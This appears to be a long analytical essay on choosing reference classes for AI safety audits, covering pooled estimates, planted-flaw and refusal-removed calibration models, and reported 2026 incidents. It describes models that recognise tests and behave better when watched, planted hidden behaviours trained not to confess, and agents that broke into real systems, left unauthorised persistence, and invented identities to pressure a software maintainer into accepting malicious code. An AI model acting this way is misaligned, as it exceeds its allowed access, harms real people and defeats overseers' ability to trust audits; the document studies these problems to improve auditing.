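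Total error counts overestimates and underestimates equally, but a regulator might not want to weigh them equally. In this example, the loose class makes the developer look safer than it is almost every time, while the close class errs in both directions. A regulator who worries more about missing a dangerous developer than about delaying a safe one might therefore choose the 20 close cases despite their larger total error.

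An auditor also doesn't know the bias in advance. She could try to measure it by comparing the two classes, but if the true failure rate in the narrow class is 10%, 20 narrow cases will show at most one failure about 39% of the time. The observed rate would then be 5% or less, and she would see no sign that the broad class's rate was too low. To find out whether she should use the narrow class, she would need more narrow cases than she has.

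### Twenty clean audits

The problem gets harder when a developer has a perfect record. Tansy, another invented developer, has had 20 audits without a serious failure, while other developers have had 20 serious failures in 200 audits, or 10%. We assume that these audits never miss a failure. Tansy's own record is the narrowest class, and its observed failure rate is 0%. The usual formula for the standard error also gives zero, which wrongly implies that 20 audits are enough to prove Tansy could never fail.

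The exact 95% upper bound on Tansy's failure rate is 13.9%, because a developer with that rate would have 20 clean audits in a row 5% of the time (0.861^20). Tansy's record therefore fits a developer that is much better than the 10% average or slightly worse. A developer with exactly the average rate would have a record this clean about 12% of the time. To bring the bound down to 1%, Tansy would need about 300 clean audits, which could take decades.

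### Choosing a class in court

Lawyers face the same choice of class in court, often with a financial reason to choose badly. Cheng (2009), in *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem*, imagines a woman who develops cancer after a chemical spill and sues. She tries to show that the spill at least doubled her risk, so she wants to compare it with a low background risk, such as the rate for women under fifty with no family history of cancer. The defendant points out that she smokes, which suggests a higher background risk. If her risk after the spill was 3%, the spill tripled it from a background risk of 1%, but raised it by only half from a background risk of 2%.

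A jury would reject a class such as women who like sushi and drive a red sedan. Lawyers on both sides know this and propose plausible classes, so the jury's intuition is little help. Cheng would treat the choice as what statisticians call model selection. If someone predicts students' grades from their hours of study, a straight line may miss a real curve in the data. A very wiggly line can follow every point but will predict new students' grades badly, because it also fits the noise. A class that is too broad is like the straight line, and one that is too narrow is like the wiggly line. Statisticians have formulas that balance fit against complexity, and Cheng would have courts use them to compare the classes the two sides propose.

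He admits that nobody knows how to find the single best model. But a court only has to decide which side's class is better, and he thinks the formulas work well for that. An argument between a developer and a regulator could work the same way. Each side would name a class, and an auditor would compare the two. The winning class might still be poor if both sides proposed bad ones.

Two common formulas for choosing between models disagree about whether Tansy belongs in its own class. One model gives Tansy and the other developers a single failure rate, estimated from all 220 audits as 9.1%. The other gives them separate rates of 0% and 10%. Separate rates improve the fit by 4.0 on the scale both formulas use. The Akaike Information Criterion subtracts 2 for each additional rate, so it favors separate rates. The Bayesian Information Criterion subtracts the natural logarithm of the number of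 cases, which is 5.4 here, so it favors the single rate. A lawyer could therefore argue about the formula instead of the class. Neither estimate of Tansy's rate is very believable, because 0% doesn't reflect how small its record is and 9.1% barely reflects that the record is clean.

In his reply to Cheng, Franklin considers the Akaike criterion workable but its theoretical basis arguably weak, especially for complicated subjects such as economics, where there is little reason to expect simple models to be right. Other methods predict well by averaging nearby data points, without keeping the number of parameters small. He prefers the more direct method of finding the features correlated with the outcome, dropping any redundant ones, and using the class of cases that share all the rest.

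One of Franklin's examples is Charles Shonubi, a Nigerian drug smuggler whose sentence depended on how much heroin he had carried through JFK Airport on seven earlier, undetected trips. The court estimated this from the amounts carried by other Nigerian smugglers caught there in the same period. Shonubi also collected tolls on the George Washington Bridge, but nobody thought other toll collectors were a better class. Franklin would have experts or opposing lawyers openly examine the background beliefs behind such judgments, since no formula supplies them.

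His method works best with plenty of data, so it suits house prices, where it can learn from hundreds of sales. For AI developers, it would be hard to measure which features matter, because only 13 organisations had published a safety framework by October 2025 and twelve yes-or-no features can combine in 4,096 ways. Auditors would have to choose most of the features from what they know about how accidents happen.

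Two years before Cheng, the legal scholars Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo argued that choosing a class depends on argument and judgement. Cheng agreed that if this were true, statistical models of evidence wouldn't have advanced the field much, and he offered model selection as a solution. *The Reference Class Problem and Mathematical Models of Inference* (2007) responds to Allen and Pardo differently. It accepts that the problem is everywhere but denies that this makes formal analysis useless or that researchers ever assumed they could find a uniquely correct class without judgement. Pardo and Allen (2017), replying to several scholars, discuss the limits of probabilistic models and how these relate to explanation-based accounts of legal proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* still lists the reference class problem among the challenges for people who analyse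 trials with probability theory.

For audits, the 2007 paper's position seems the most useful. An auditor can choose a class by judgement and still calculate what follows from it, and others can see from the calculation which judgement to question.

### Combining a developer's record with its class

Auditors don't have to choose between Tansy's record and the class average. With partial pooling, an auditor treats the class average as if it were a number of additional audits of Tansy, then calculates:

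estimated rate = (imagined failures + actual failures) / (imagined audits + actual audits)

Suppose Chloe treats the class as worth 10 audits. At the class average of 10%, that adds 1 imagined failure, so her estimate for Tansy is 1 failure in 30 audits, or 3.3%. Ben treats the class as worth 100 audits, which adds 10 imagined failures, so his estimate is 10 in 120, or 8.3%. They agree about Tansy's record, the class average and the formula, so their estimates differ only because they give the class different weights.

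The number of imagined audits reflects how similar the auditor thinks developers are. In the standard version of this model, Chloe's 10 means developers' true failure rates typically differ from the average by about 9 percentage points, while Ben's 100 means they differ by about 3. Chloe would estimate 10% regardless of Tansy's record if she thought all developers had exactly the same rate, and she would use only that record if she thought the class was uninformative about Tansy.

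The difference can decide whether Tansy gets approval. If the limit is a failure rate of 5%, Chloe puts the chance that Tansy meets it at about 77%, and Ben puts it at about 8%. Much of this gap existed before Tansy's first audit, when Chloe would have said 37% and Ben 3%.

Statisticians call cases "exchangeable" for someone if, given what she knows, she could swap them without changing any of her probability judgements. An auditor who considers all 220 audits exchangeable, whichever developer they concern, should put them all together. Partial pooling requires only that each developer's audits be exchangeable with each other and that the auditor, before seeing any results, have no reason to expect one developer to do better than another. She can still think some developers are safer than others, as long as she couldn't have said beforehand which ones.

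Both conditions can fail. If Tansy has always had three times as many safety staff as its competitors, an auditor might reasonably have expected it to do better, so she should compare it with other well-staffed developers or adjust the class average. Tansy's own audits may also differ from one another. If it changed its training method five releases ago, and an auditor thinks the first 15 audits no longer apply, she has only 5 clean audits left. Chloe's estimate then rises to 6.7% and Ben's to 9.5%, though neither has learned of any failure.

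With enough developers, audit data could show how much they really differ. If each had 20 audits, a developer's number of failures would typically differ from the average by about 2.2 if Chloe is right and 1.5 if Ben is right. A hundred developers would make it fairly clear which figure was closer, but with five, chance could easily produce either. Tansy's record is also slight evidence for Chloe's view. A randomly chosen developer would have a 31% chance of 20 clean audits if Chloe is right and a 15% chance if Ben is, a likelihood ratio of about 2.

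Careful developers could object to a weight as heavy as Ben's. Suppose another developer has 4 serious failures in 20 audits. Ben would estimate its rate at 11.7%, only slightly worse than Tansy's 8.3%, so Tansy would get little reward for its clean record. With Chloe's weight, the other developer's estimate is 16.7%, five times Tansy's. But Chloe's lighter weight also makes lucky developers look better than they are. The right weight is hard to determine without evidence about how much developers differ, so an auditor should probably publish the estimate for several weights.

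Partial pooling also helps with Reichenbach's rule, which tells people to give up on a narrow class if its statistics are unreliable. Pooling lets them keep the narrow class and use the broader one to fill in what is missing. In *On the preference for more specific reference classes*, Thorn (2017) makes a related philosophical argument. He argues that people can often use a precise frequency for the broad class to judge precisely the frequency in the narrow class, and then reason from the narrow one, so they don't have to choose between a precise figure and the more relevant class.

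### Testing two models where they disagree

Roth and Tolbert are more optimistic about problems that involve many predictions. They start with a hospital that uses a statistical model to predict which patients will need readmission, so that it can send nurses to their homes. A second model might look just as accurate but select different patients. They argue that the hospital can always resolve such a disagreement if it has enough data.

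A model is consistent with a reference class if its average prediction over the class is within a chosen tolerance of the actual frequency there. For example, if a model predicts an average readmission rate of 21% for patients over 70 and 20% of them are readmitted, it is consistent with that class to within 2 percentage points. This is a weak requirement, since a model that predicted 21% for each of those patients would also meet it. But a model can be consistent with many overlapping classes at once, and there are known methods for building such a model.

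Now suppose two teams build models, called red and blue, to predict which tasks Larkspur's assistant will fail. Both models are consistent with the failure rates in every class anyone has checked, such as short questions and long jobs. But on a fifth of the tasks, the red model's prediction is more than 5 percentage points higher than the blue model's. The average predicted chance of failure on those tasks is 12% for the red model and 4% for the blue.

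The auditors treat those tasks as a new reference class. The two averages are 8 points apart, so at least one model must be wrong by 4 points or more. The auditors run the tasks and find that 5% fail. The red model's predictions for this class are therefore 7 points too high on average, and its team can correct them by lowering each one by 7 points, or to zero if that would make it negative. This reduces the model's average squared error, the usual measure of accuracy. The auditors then look for another large group of tasks on which the models disagree, and do the same. Each correction reduces the squared error by at least a fixed amount and the error can't fall below zero, so the process has to end.

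When the procedure ends, the models give nearly the same prediction for nearly every task. In Roth and Tolbert's example, they differ by more than 5 points on at most 5% of cases, with 95% confidence. This takes on the order of 800 rounds and 34,000 data points if the starting models are already fairly accurate. These figures leave out constant factors in the proof and assume analysts carefully reuse the same data between rounds. With fresh data in every round, the corresponding figure is about 960,000 data points. The amount of data doesn't depend on how many features the models use, so a team can describe each task in as much detail as it likes.

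None of this works for a single case. Suppose one model gives Tansy a 5% chance of breaching its limit next year and another gives it 40%. A breach would be fairly strong evidence for the second model, since it is eight times as probable on that model, but a year without one would hardly favour either. Either way there is only one outcome, so there is no frequency to compare with the two predictions. Alfred either paid or didn't, and finding out would not show whether 10% or 33% had been the better estimate. Roth and Tolbert accept that their method doesn't solve this problem. Even after two models have gone through the whole process, Tansy could be among the 5% of cases on which they still disagree.

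### Many prompts and few developers

An AI audit can involve many predictions about very few companies. Auditors can run 34,000 test prompts on one model in a reasonable time, so Roth and Tolbert's method could help them predict which prompts it will fail. That would help them choose what to test. If two audit teams disagree about whether the model is riskier on medical questions or on coding tasks, they can find the prompts on which their predictions differ and run more of them. The results would apply to customers only if the test prompts resembled what customers ask.

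The method can't settle a disagreement about how safe developers are in general, because each developer counts as one case. For 13 developers, the formula that gave 34,000 data points gives a tolerance of about 47 percentage points. The formula is designed for large samples and isn't accurate for one this small, but the figure shows how little the method could guarantee. Auditors might be unable to rule out either a model that gave Tansy a 10% chance of being unsafe or one that gave it a 50% chance.

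Testing each developer on more prompts doesn't fix this, because all of a company's answers reflect the same training methods, staff and mistakes. Suppose auditors measure ten developers' failure rates on a common set of prompts, and their true rates typically differ from the average by 9 points, as Chloe assumed for audits. Even with a million prompts each, the estimated average of the class would have a standard error of about 2.9 points, because it comes from only ten developers. A prediction for an eleventh developer would typically be off by about 9.5 points, and doubling the number of developers would reduce that only to about 9.2. Most of the remaining error comes from how much developers differ from each other, so auditors can reduce it only by learning more about the eleventh developer.

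## Whether an unsafe model would also have passed

A pass is stronger evidence that a model is safe the more often unsafe models fail the same audit. To measure how often they fail, auditors need models they already know to be unsafe. We assumed earlier that Larkspur's auditors had 50 of these, but real auditors have to make or find them.

### Where unsafe models come from

The cheapest way to make an unsafe model is to remove the safety training from an ordinary one. The result resembles a model whose developer skipped that training, or a downloaded model whose user removed it. It doesn't resemble a model that refuses obviously harmful requests but has a subtler fault, and it doesn't conceal its faults.

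Researchers can also plant a specific flaw, such as a secret preference for one country's interests, and train the model to deny having it. They then know what another team should find. But they chose the flaw and trained it in separately, whereas a natural flaw arises by accident over months of training.

Models that passed an audit and later turned out to be unsafe are the closest match to what auditors worry about, because nobody designed their flaws. But there are few of them, and they are usually less capable than the models that auditors now examine. The class also leaves out models whose flaws nobody has discovered. Suppose 100 past models had serious flaws. The audit caught 40, another 20 came to light later, and the remaining 40 never did. The audit's sensitivity was 40%, but auditors would calculate 67%, because they know about only 60 flawed models.

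Nobody seems to have published a detection rate for a class of this kind. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) may eventually have the data to estimate one. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI is checking its past evaluations for unnoticed misbehaviour, after agents in its tests targeted real people in July 2026.

### Models with their refusals removed

*When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) used altered models to check an audit designed for a Norwegian public agency. The agency wants to choose between language models but has no Norwegian safety benchmark with known right answers. The paper's tool, SimpleAudit, uses three models. An auditor model plays the user in a conversation about a chosen concern, the target model replies, and a judge model grades the conversation from 0 (the most severe failure) to 4. The tool converts the average grade to a score out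 of 100 and reports the share of zeros separately, because a good average can hide severe failures.

The scores are valid only if every model faces the same scenarios, grading rules, auditor and judge, with the same number of turns, sampling settings and repeat runs. Changing any of these creates a new test, whose scores aren't comparable with the old ones. If they all stay fixed, an agency can say that one model scored higher than another or that the difference came mostly from one kind of scenario. Gautam and colleagues rule out using the scores to certify that a model is safe, that it complies with the law or that the test covered every hazard.

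To check that the scores measure something relevant to safety, Gautam and colleagues took three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 model and an altered version of each, which had similar abilities but had its tendency to refuse harmful requests removed. They ran each model through eight Norwegian scenarios 10 times. They measured separation as the chance that a randomly chosen run of the safe model scores higher than a randomly chosen run of its altered version, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. With the largest local model as both auditor and judge, separation was 1.00, 0.98 and 1.00 for the three sizes. Across all the combinations of auditor and judge that they considered reliable, it ranged from 0.89 to 1.00.

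The scores also depended more on the target than on the auditor or judge, and averaging repeated runs made them more stable. A single run of a safe model typically differed from its 10-run score by 8.3 points, while an average of nine runs differed by 0.9 points.

This is good evidence that SimpleAudit can detect missing refusals, but it doesn't measure the audit's sensitivity to unsafe models in general. Ten runs of one altered model test only one unsafe model, and all three altered models came from the same family. Gautam and colleagues acknowledge that the contrast doesn't cover all unsafe behaviour.

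The separation figures don't provide a pass mark either, because they compare each model only with its own altered version. Suppose a small safe model scores 30 and its altered version 10, while a large safe model scores 80 and its altered version 40. Separation is perfect at both sizes, but any pass mark low enough to pass the small safe model also passes the large altered one, which scores 40.

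Gautam and colleagues also tried Petri, an auditing tool from Anthropic that grades conversations on 38 scales. Its scale for "concerning" behaviour separated the safe and altered models almost perfectly. Its scale for unprompted bizarre behaviour had separation figures of 0.83, 0.39 and 0.54 for the three sizes, so a good result on that scale would be very weak evidence that a model still had its refusals. A calibration class can therefore show which parts of an audit to ignore when looking for a given kind of flaw.

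### When a stronger auditor looks worse

Using a more capable auditor model made the separation figures worse in this study, even though such a model should find more failures. The table shows the results with the mid-sized judge.

| Target model | Mid-sized auditor | Large auditor |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 0.970 | 0.890 |
| 9 billion parameters | 0.995 | 0.905 |
| 35 billion parameters | 1.000 | 0.995 |

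The altered models already score close to zero, so a stronger auditor can't lower their scores much. It can still find more failures in the safe models, which brings their scores closer to the altered models' scores. Suppose safe runs score between 50 and 70 with a mild auditor, and altered runs between 0 and 10. With a stronger auditor, safe runs might score between 5 and 30 and altered runs between 0 and 8. The two ranges now overlap, although the stronger auditor has revealed more about both kinds of model.

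When Gautam and colleagues used a much stronger model as the auditor, the differences between safe models almost disappeared. Michael Riegler, one of the researchers, calls this a "Goldilocks problem" in *Testing AI safety when no benchmarks exist*, an account from Simula, the research centre behind the study. He recommends using an auditor about as capable as the models being compared.

That is sensible advice for an agency choosing between two models. It is less suitable for a regulator that wants to know whether either is safe enough, because both may deserve low scores. "Safe" in this study meant only that a model still had its standard safety training. A regulator that chose a milder auditor to get better separation could overlook real failures in the models it calls safe.

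Weak auditors cause the opposite error. *ANCHOR* (2026), which tests how AI agents respond to malicious users, argues that existing auditor models either refuse to play such a user or fail to elicit the harm, so they underestimate catastrophic risk. Weak judges have a similar effect. In the Norwegian study, the smallest judge passed or assigned low severity to 44% of the cases that the strongest judge rated serious. The two larger local judges did so in about 10% of those cases.

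### Searching for planted flaws

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested how well an AI investigator finds planted flaws. They gave each copy of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour, they trained some copies on conversations that demonstrated it and others on documents that described it. They then trained each copy not to confess, using one of two methods, which made 56 models in all.

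The investigator, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. After each investigation it submitted 10 guesses, and succeeded if any matched the planted behaviour. It succeeded 35.5% of the time using only ordinary chat, and 58.0% with the best tool, which gave the model many varied pieces of text to continue. Some tools lowered the success rate. One that pushed models towards honesty cut it to 22.3%, partly because the models reported faults they didn't have and the investigator followed false leads.

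How the researchers trained the models mattered as much as the tools. Averaged across tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest combination of training methods and 22.2% on the hardest, although both covered the same 14 behaviours. If safe models passed an audit 90% of the time, a pass would raise Ben's 50% estimate to about 65% at the higher detection rate, but only to 54% at the lower.

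Neither figure is a reliable estimate of a real audit's sensitivity. The investigator knew there was something to find and could make 10 guesses, which made success easier. All 56 models had a planted flaw, so the success rates don't show how often the investigator would accuse a safe model. If it listed 10 suspicions about every model, it would catch many flaws but also raise many false alarms. But a more capable investigator might do better, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect better tools to help. They also cite an earlier exercise in which three of four human teams found a hidden objective.

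They warn that natural flaws may be harder to find than planted ones, because narrow training tends to change a small and recognisable part of a model, whereas a flaw that emerges during ordinary training may be more diffuse. They don't know which of their training methods produces models most like future ones, so they recommend testing auditing tools on many kinds of model.

The ranking of tools may also differ between groups. The best tool found 86.6% of the flaws in the easiest group, but in the hardest group no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A company that calibrated its audit only on the easiest group would probably choose the wrong tool and trust it too much.

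An overall detection rate can also hide which flaws an audit misses. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) describes a similar search for flaws in statistical models that predict patient outcomes. In all three runs, the AI auditor found a flaw that changed the predictions for only 1% of patients but missed one that affected 18%, though the missed flaw changed each prediction much less.

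### Models that recognise a test

A calibration class can also mislead if its members behave the same way in tests and in use but the audited model doesn't. Suppose an audit catches 60% of the unsafe models in its calibration class, none of which recognise tests. If half of the unsafe models on the market do recognise tests and behave well in them, the audit catches only 30% of unsafe models, but the auditors would still report 60%. Adding more models of the same kind to the class would make the 60% figure more precise without correcting this error.

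Recent models are fairly good at telling tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models a mixture of test conversations and real ones. The chance that a model rated a random test conversation as more test-like than a random real one ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than their predecessors. These figures measure how well models recognise tests when asked, not whether they consider the possibility unprompted or act on it.

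*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for how often models recognize tests unprompted. Anthropic found internal signs of such recognition in about 26% of problems from a coding benchmark and 16% of cases in a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations. In about 9% of transcripts from one alignment test, Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned that it might be in a test. Auditors who count only written mentions would therefore probably underestimate how often models recognize tests.

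Recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does. *SayDo* (2026) tested models on hazardous tasks, some of which involved controlling a simulated robot. Among cases with visible reasoning, models suspected a test in 19% of those requiring a single reply and 6% of those where the model kept acting and observing the results. *SayDo* found no systematic effect of this suspicion on outcomes. One model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, behaved unsafely in 24% of the cases where it suspected a test and 39% of the others. The suspicion may have made it more careful, but obvious hazards could also have made it both suspect a test and refuse. In another case, a model reasoned that it was in a simulated test where refusing might be correct, then carried out the hazardous instruction anyway.

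An audit can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave badly in a test because it realises that its actions have no real consequences.

Vishwarupe and colleagues prove that an average score can't show whether a model behaves differently in tests than in ordinary use. One model might misbehave half the time in every setting, while another always misbehaves in test-like settings and never in ordinary ones. Both score 50% if the two settings are weighted equally, so auditors have to report each setting separately to see the difference.

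A gap between a model's behavior in tests and in use weakens some claims more than others. If a model did something dangerous in a test, it can do it under those conditions, whatever it does in use. A claim about how often it happens is less certain, and a claim that the rate is below a limit may be false. In their example, a model schemes in 5% of tests and the limit is 10%. If the rate in use is 20 percentage points higher, the model schemes 25% of the time, which is over the limit.

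### Measuring the gap

Defenders of testing can reply that auditors can measure how much it matters that a model recognises a test, by reducing that recognition and seeing whether behaviour changes. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6 and reported "modest increases" in some kinds of misbehaviour, especially cooperation with harmful instructions, and limited effects elsewhere. thezvi quotes these results in *Claude Opus 4.6* and agrees that recognition wasn't distorting the evaluations much yet. For the later Opus 4.8, Anthropic again described the effects as modest but worth watching.

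These measurements are also hard to interpret. Anthropic notes that wondering whether it is being tested may be part of how the model spots people who want to misuse it. If so, the model would also wonder this in real use, and removing the suspicion would exaggerate the gap. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite a less reassuring result from OpenAI and Apollo Research. Training against covert behaviour reduced it in tests but also made models more aware of their situation, which may explain part of the improvement.

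If auditors know what share of failures an audit catches, they can estimate how many it missed. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) gives this correction for audits that add the failures they uncover to those already known. If an audit catches 60% of failures and finds 12, the best estimate of the total is 12 divided by 0.6, or 20. If nobody knows the share, 12 is only a minimum. The paper adds that an audit that estimates a success rate from a sample can instead overstate failures, for instance by sampling only the hardest cases.

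The 60% detection rate still has to come from a calibration class. If the failures in that class were too easy to catch and the audit really catches 30% of failures, there are about 40 failures, twice the "corrected" figure of 20. The detection rate can also fall over time. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* shows that if detection gets worse as models grow, measured alignment can stay flat while true alignment declines.

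Even measuring test recognition depends on a comparison class. Li and colleagues found that 11% of the variation in how test-like real conversations looked came from which model wrote the replies, enough to change the ranking of models. They recommend using conversations from the audited model's own family as the comparison, and offer a partial correction for when there are too few.

The reply works best for models whose ability to recognize an audit can be detected and reduced by auditors. The effects of this recognition measured so far are too small to justify ignoring audits, but they come from models that mostly make little effort to hide anything. If a model hides both its recognition and its flaw, auditors have no good estimate of how much its behavior differs outside the audit.

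### The situations in the test

An audit's test situations are also a reference class, and its results may not carry over to tasks unlike the ones it sampled. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's report on its own model, acknowledges that its alignment audits don't establish what the model would do in deployment. Every case of unauthorised persistence the audits found came from a single scenario, so they would have measured a rate of zero without it.

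The way people reach a model can also matter. Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, put 401 multiple-choice questions to OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Instant through both the ChatGPT website and the API, the interface programmers use. They asked each question three times with web search on and three with it off. The questions came from BBQ, a test of social bias, and SafetyBench, which covers several safety topics. The table gives the share of correct answers.

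| Benchmark | API, no search | Website, no search | API, with search | Website, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 81.9% | 79.1% | 77.8% | 75.9% |
| SafetyBench | 88.5% | 85.9% | 80.6% | 84.4% |

On SafetyBench, the API scored higher than the website with search off, and the website scored higher with search on. If a regulator set the pass mark at 85%, the model would pass on both with search off and fail on both with search on. The model also gave inconsistent answers to up to 21% of the questions when Encarnación and colleagues repeated them under the same conditions. But answers differed more between the website and the API than between repeated runs on either, so chance alone doesn't explain the difference between the two.

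These results apply to people who used that version of ChatGPT without logging in. They give auditors a good reason to test a product in the form customers use, but they don't show how search would affect another company's model. They are also weak evidence about long tasks in which a model acts on a computer, because choosing a wrong answer in a quiz is very different from deleting someone's files.

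Language and subject can change a comparison even more. In a separate part of the Norwegian study, Qwen3.5 with 27 billion parameters outscored Google's Gemma 3 of the same size by an average of 62 points on three sets of English scenarios, but only 16 on four Norwegian sets. The sets covered different subjects, so language may not explain the whole change. A Norwegian agency that relied on the English result would still greatly overestimate the difference it was likely to see.

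### 122 runs with live internet

AISI's tests in July 2026 show how much the rate of unsanctioned actions can depend on the setting. AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network 122 times, using agents based on seven models. To measure their full ability, it gave the agents access to the live internet and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions caused real-world harm. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI described the case in its technical report as its clearest example of sustained, potentially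 deceptive behaviour towards a real person without specific instructions.

Ten runs out of 122 is about 8%, but that average describes none of the models well. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). The remaining five models took no such actions, but their 44 combined runs are too few to show that they wouldn't.

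Even the 21% isn't a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do this if AISI repeated the exercise. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, so the runs weren't independent. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without exceeding its scope, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI is still unsure when the agents understood that their actions were real.

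The runs show that Mythos 5 can try to deceive real people without being specifically told to. They don't provide a failure rate for its customers, who use it with filters and mostly for other work. AISI has seen no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests and says it can't yet estimate how likely it is elsewhere. The result is more relevant to researchers and developers who run capable agents with open internet access and no filters, a setting that an audit of the public product wouldn't sample.

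## From audited models to the developer as a whole

A developer runs many models in many settings, and auditors see only some of them. Suppose Larkspur has ten models and one is unsafe. If auditors pick three at random and test them perfectly, they will miss the unsafe one 70% of the time. If Larkspur picks the three, the auditors may miss it every time. Even if auditors test all ten, some may still be unsafe. If each model has a 95% chance of being safe after its audit, and the chances are independent, there is about a 60% chance that all ten are safe.

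Brundage and colleagues call the mistake of judging a company by its most visible or best-behaved system "portfolio blindness". They describe other ways accurate findings about one part of a company can mislead auditors about the whole. Engineers may give an audited model a new tool or loosen a filter, so customers no longer use the system the auditors tested. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still cause harm inside software that chains many actions together. A company may also guard its product well but store the model carelessly, in which case a thief can run it without the safeguards. At least two leading developers have had AI research stolen.

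The incidents of summer 2026 fit this description. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, and that one of the models was an internal research model. Anthropic ran these tests without the classifiers and monitoring it uses to prevent misuse of its released models. An audit of the public product would have covered neither the research model nor the unprotected tests.

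A developer's practices also change after an audit or an accident. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic describes a new classifier that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test environment before they run. Anthropic's record from before this change may make its current practices look worse than they are. A clean record could also make a company's practices look better than they are if it has since relaxed its controls.

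### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its models, computing hardware and decision-making. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. The costs are their rough estimates, and the conclusions paraphrase their examples.

| Level | Length and cost | What an auditor might conclude | What the audit could miss |
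|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–$600,000 | In three weeks of testing, we found no sign that this system reliably helps with new cyberattacks | Undisclosed models, and practices that differ from the documents |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months, $1 million or more | We reproduced the company's own tests, and it followed its release rules for this model | Problems in areas nobody sampled, and long-running concealment |
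| AAL-3, high | Several years, perhaps several million dollars a year | The company has no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Deception that compromises the monitoring or the hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, perhaps several million dollars a year | The company kept to the agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Entirely new methods of evasion |

At AAL-1, auditors query several versions of a system and mostly trust what the company tells them. At AAL-2, they also read internal records, interview staff and repeat a sample of the company's tests. At AAL-3, they have access to everything, including the insides of the models and a continuous account of how the company uses its computers. AAL-4 adds tamper-evident logs, surprise inspections and rewards for whistleblowers, because it is meant for people who assume the company will cheat, such as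 the other party to an arms control treaty.

Readers can learn little about the company as a whole from an AAL-1 audit. At AAL-2, auditors still have to assume that the areas they sampled are typical of the rest, so those areas become the reference class for the whole company. Every activity is presumed to be in scope only from AAL-3 upwards. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier developers in general and, soon, AAL-2 for the most advanced. In January 2026, they thought AAL-2 would be ready by mid-year if companies invested in it, and the higher levels not before 2027. OpenAI's November pilot is long enough for AAL-2, but critics noted that it doesn't check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

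Deeper access also doesn't solve the calibration problem. Researchers can plant flaws in models to measure how often an audit misses them, but they can't build 50 flawed companies to test audits of developers the same way. So an auditor who finds nothing wrong at AAL-2 can describe what she checked but can't calculate how often an unsafe developer would have passed.

### Four developers out of how many?

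The base rate of unsafe developers is also hard to estimate, partly because there is no agreement on which ones are unsafe. It is easier to count developers that have themselves disclosed or confirmed that a model got into outside systems without authorisation, so the table covers those. Most of the cases come from the Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026).

| Developer | What its models entered | How the cases came to light |
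|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face in July, and an Australian health statistics portal in June | Hugging Face detected the intrusion, and Australia's prime minister announced the portal breach |
| Anthropic | Outside organisations' systems, in four incidents | Anthropic searched its own test records |
| Meta | One company | Meta disclosed it in August |
| Google | Three companies in May | Google confirmed it in September, after The Wall Street Journal asked |

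The number of incidents depends on how people separate them. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the models that attacked Hugging Face had already entered a customer's account on the cloud platform Modal. That intrusion could be a separate incident or part of the same one. Counting developers avoids that question, and there were still four as of late November 2026.

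It is less clear how many developers these four should be counted out of. Six companies, these four plus Nvidia and xAI, signed a White House accord on AI safety in September 2026. Thirteen companies had published safety frameworks by October 2025. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined twelve companies that had promised a framework at a summit in Seoul and published one. They listed six more that had promised one but not published it, so 18 had made the promise in total.

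Suppose Larkspur belongs to all of these groups, and an auditor wants to know whether it has had an incident of this kind. She audits the whole company, using an audit that is 4.5 times as likely to come back clean if there was no incident as if there was one. The last column gives her estimate after a clean result.

| Reference class | Share with an incident | 95% interval | Larkspur after a clean audit |
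|---|---|---|---|
| Accord signatories | 4 of 6 (67%) | 22%–96% | 31% |
| Published a framework after Seoul | 4 of 12 (33%) | 10%–65% | 10% |
| Published any framework by October 2025 | 4 of 13 (31%) | 9%–61% | 9% |
| Promised a framework at Seoul | 4 of 18 (22%) | 6%–48% | 6% |

Choosing the 13 companies instead of the six changes the estimate exactly as much as the audit does. An auditor who starts with the six and gets a clean result ends at 31%, the same estimate that an auditor using the 13 starts with. If a regulator required the chance of an incident to be below 10%, Larkspur would meet the requirement after a clean audit if the auditor used the 13, but would still be far above the limit if the auditor used the six.

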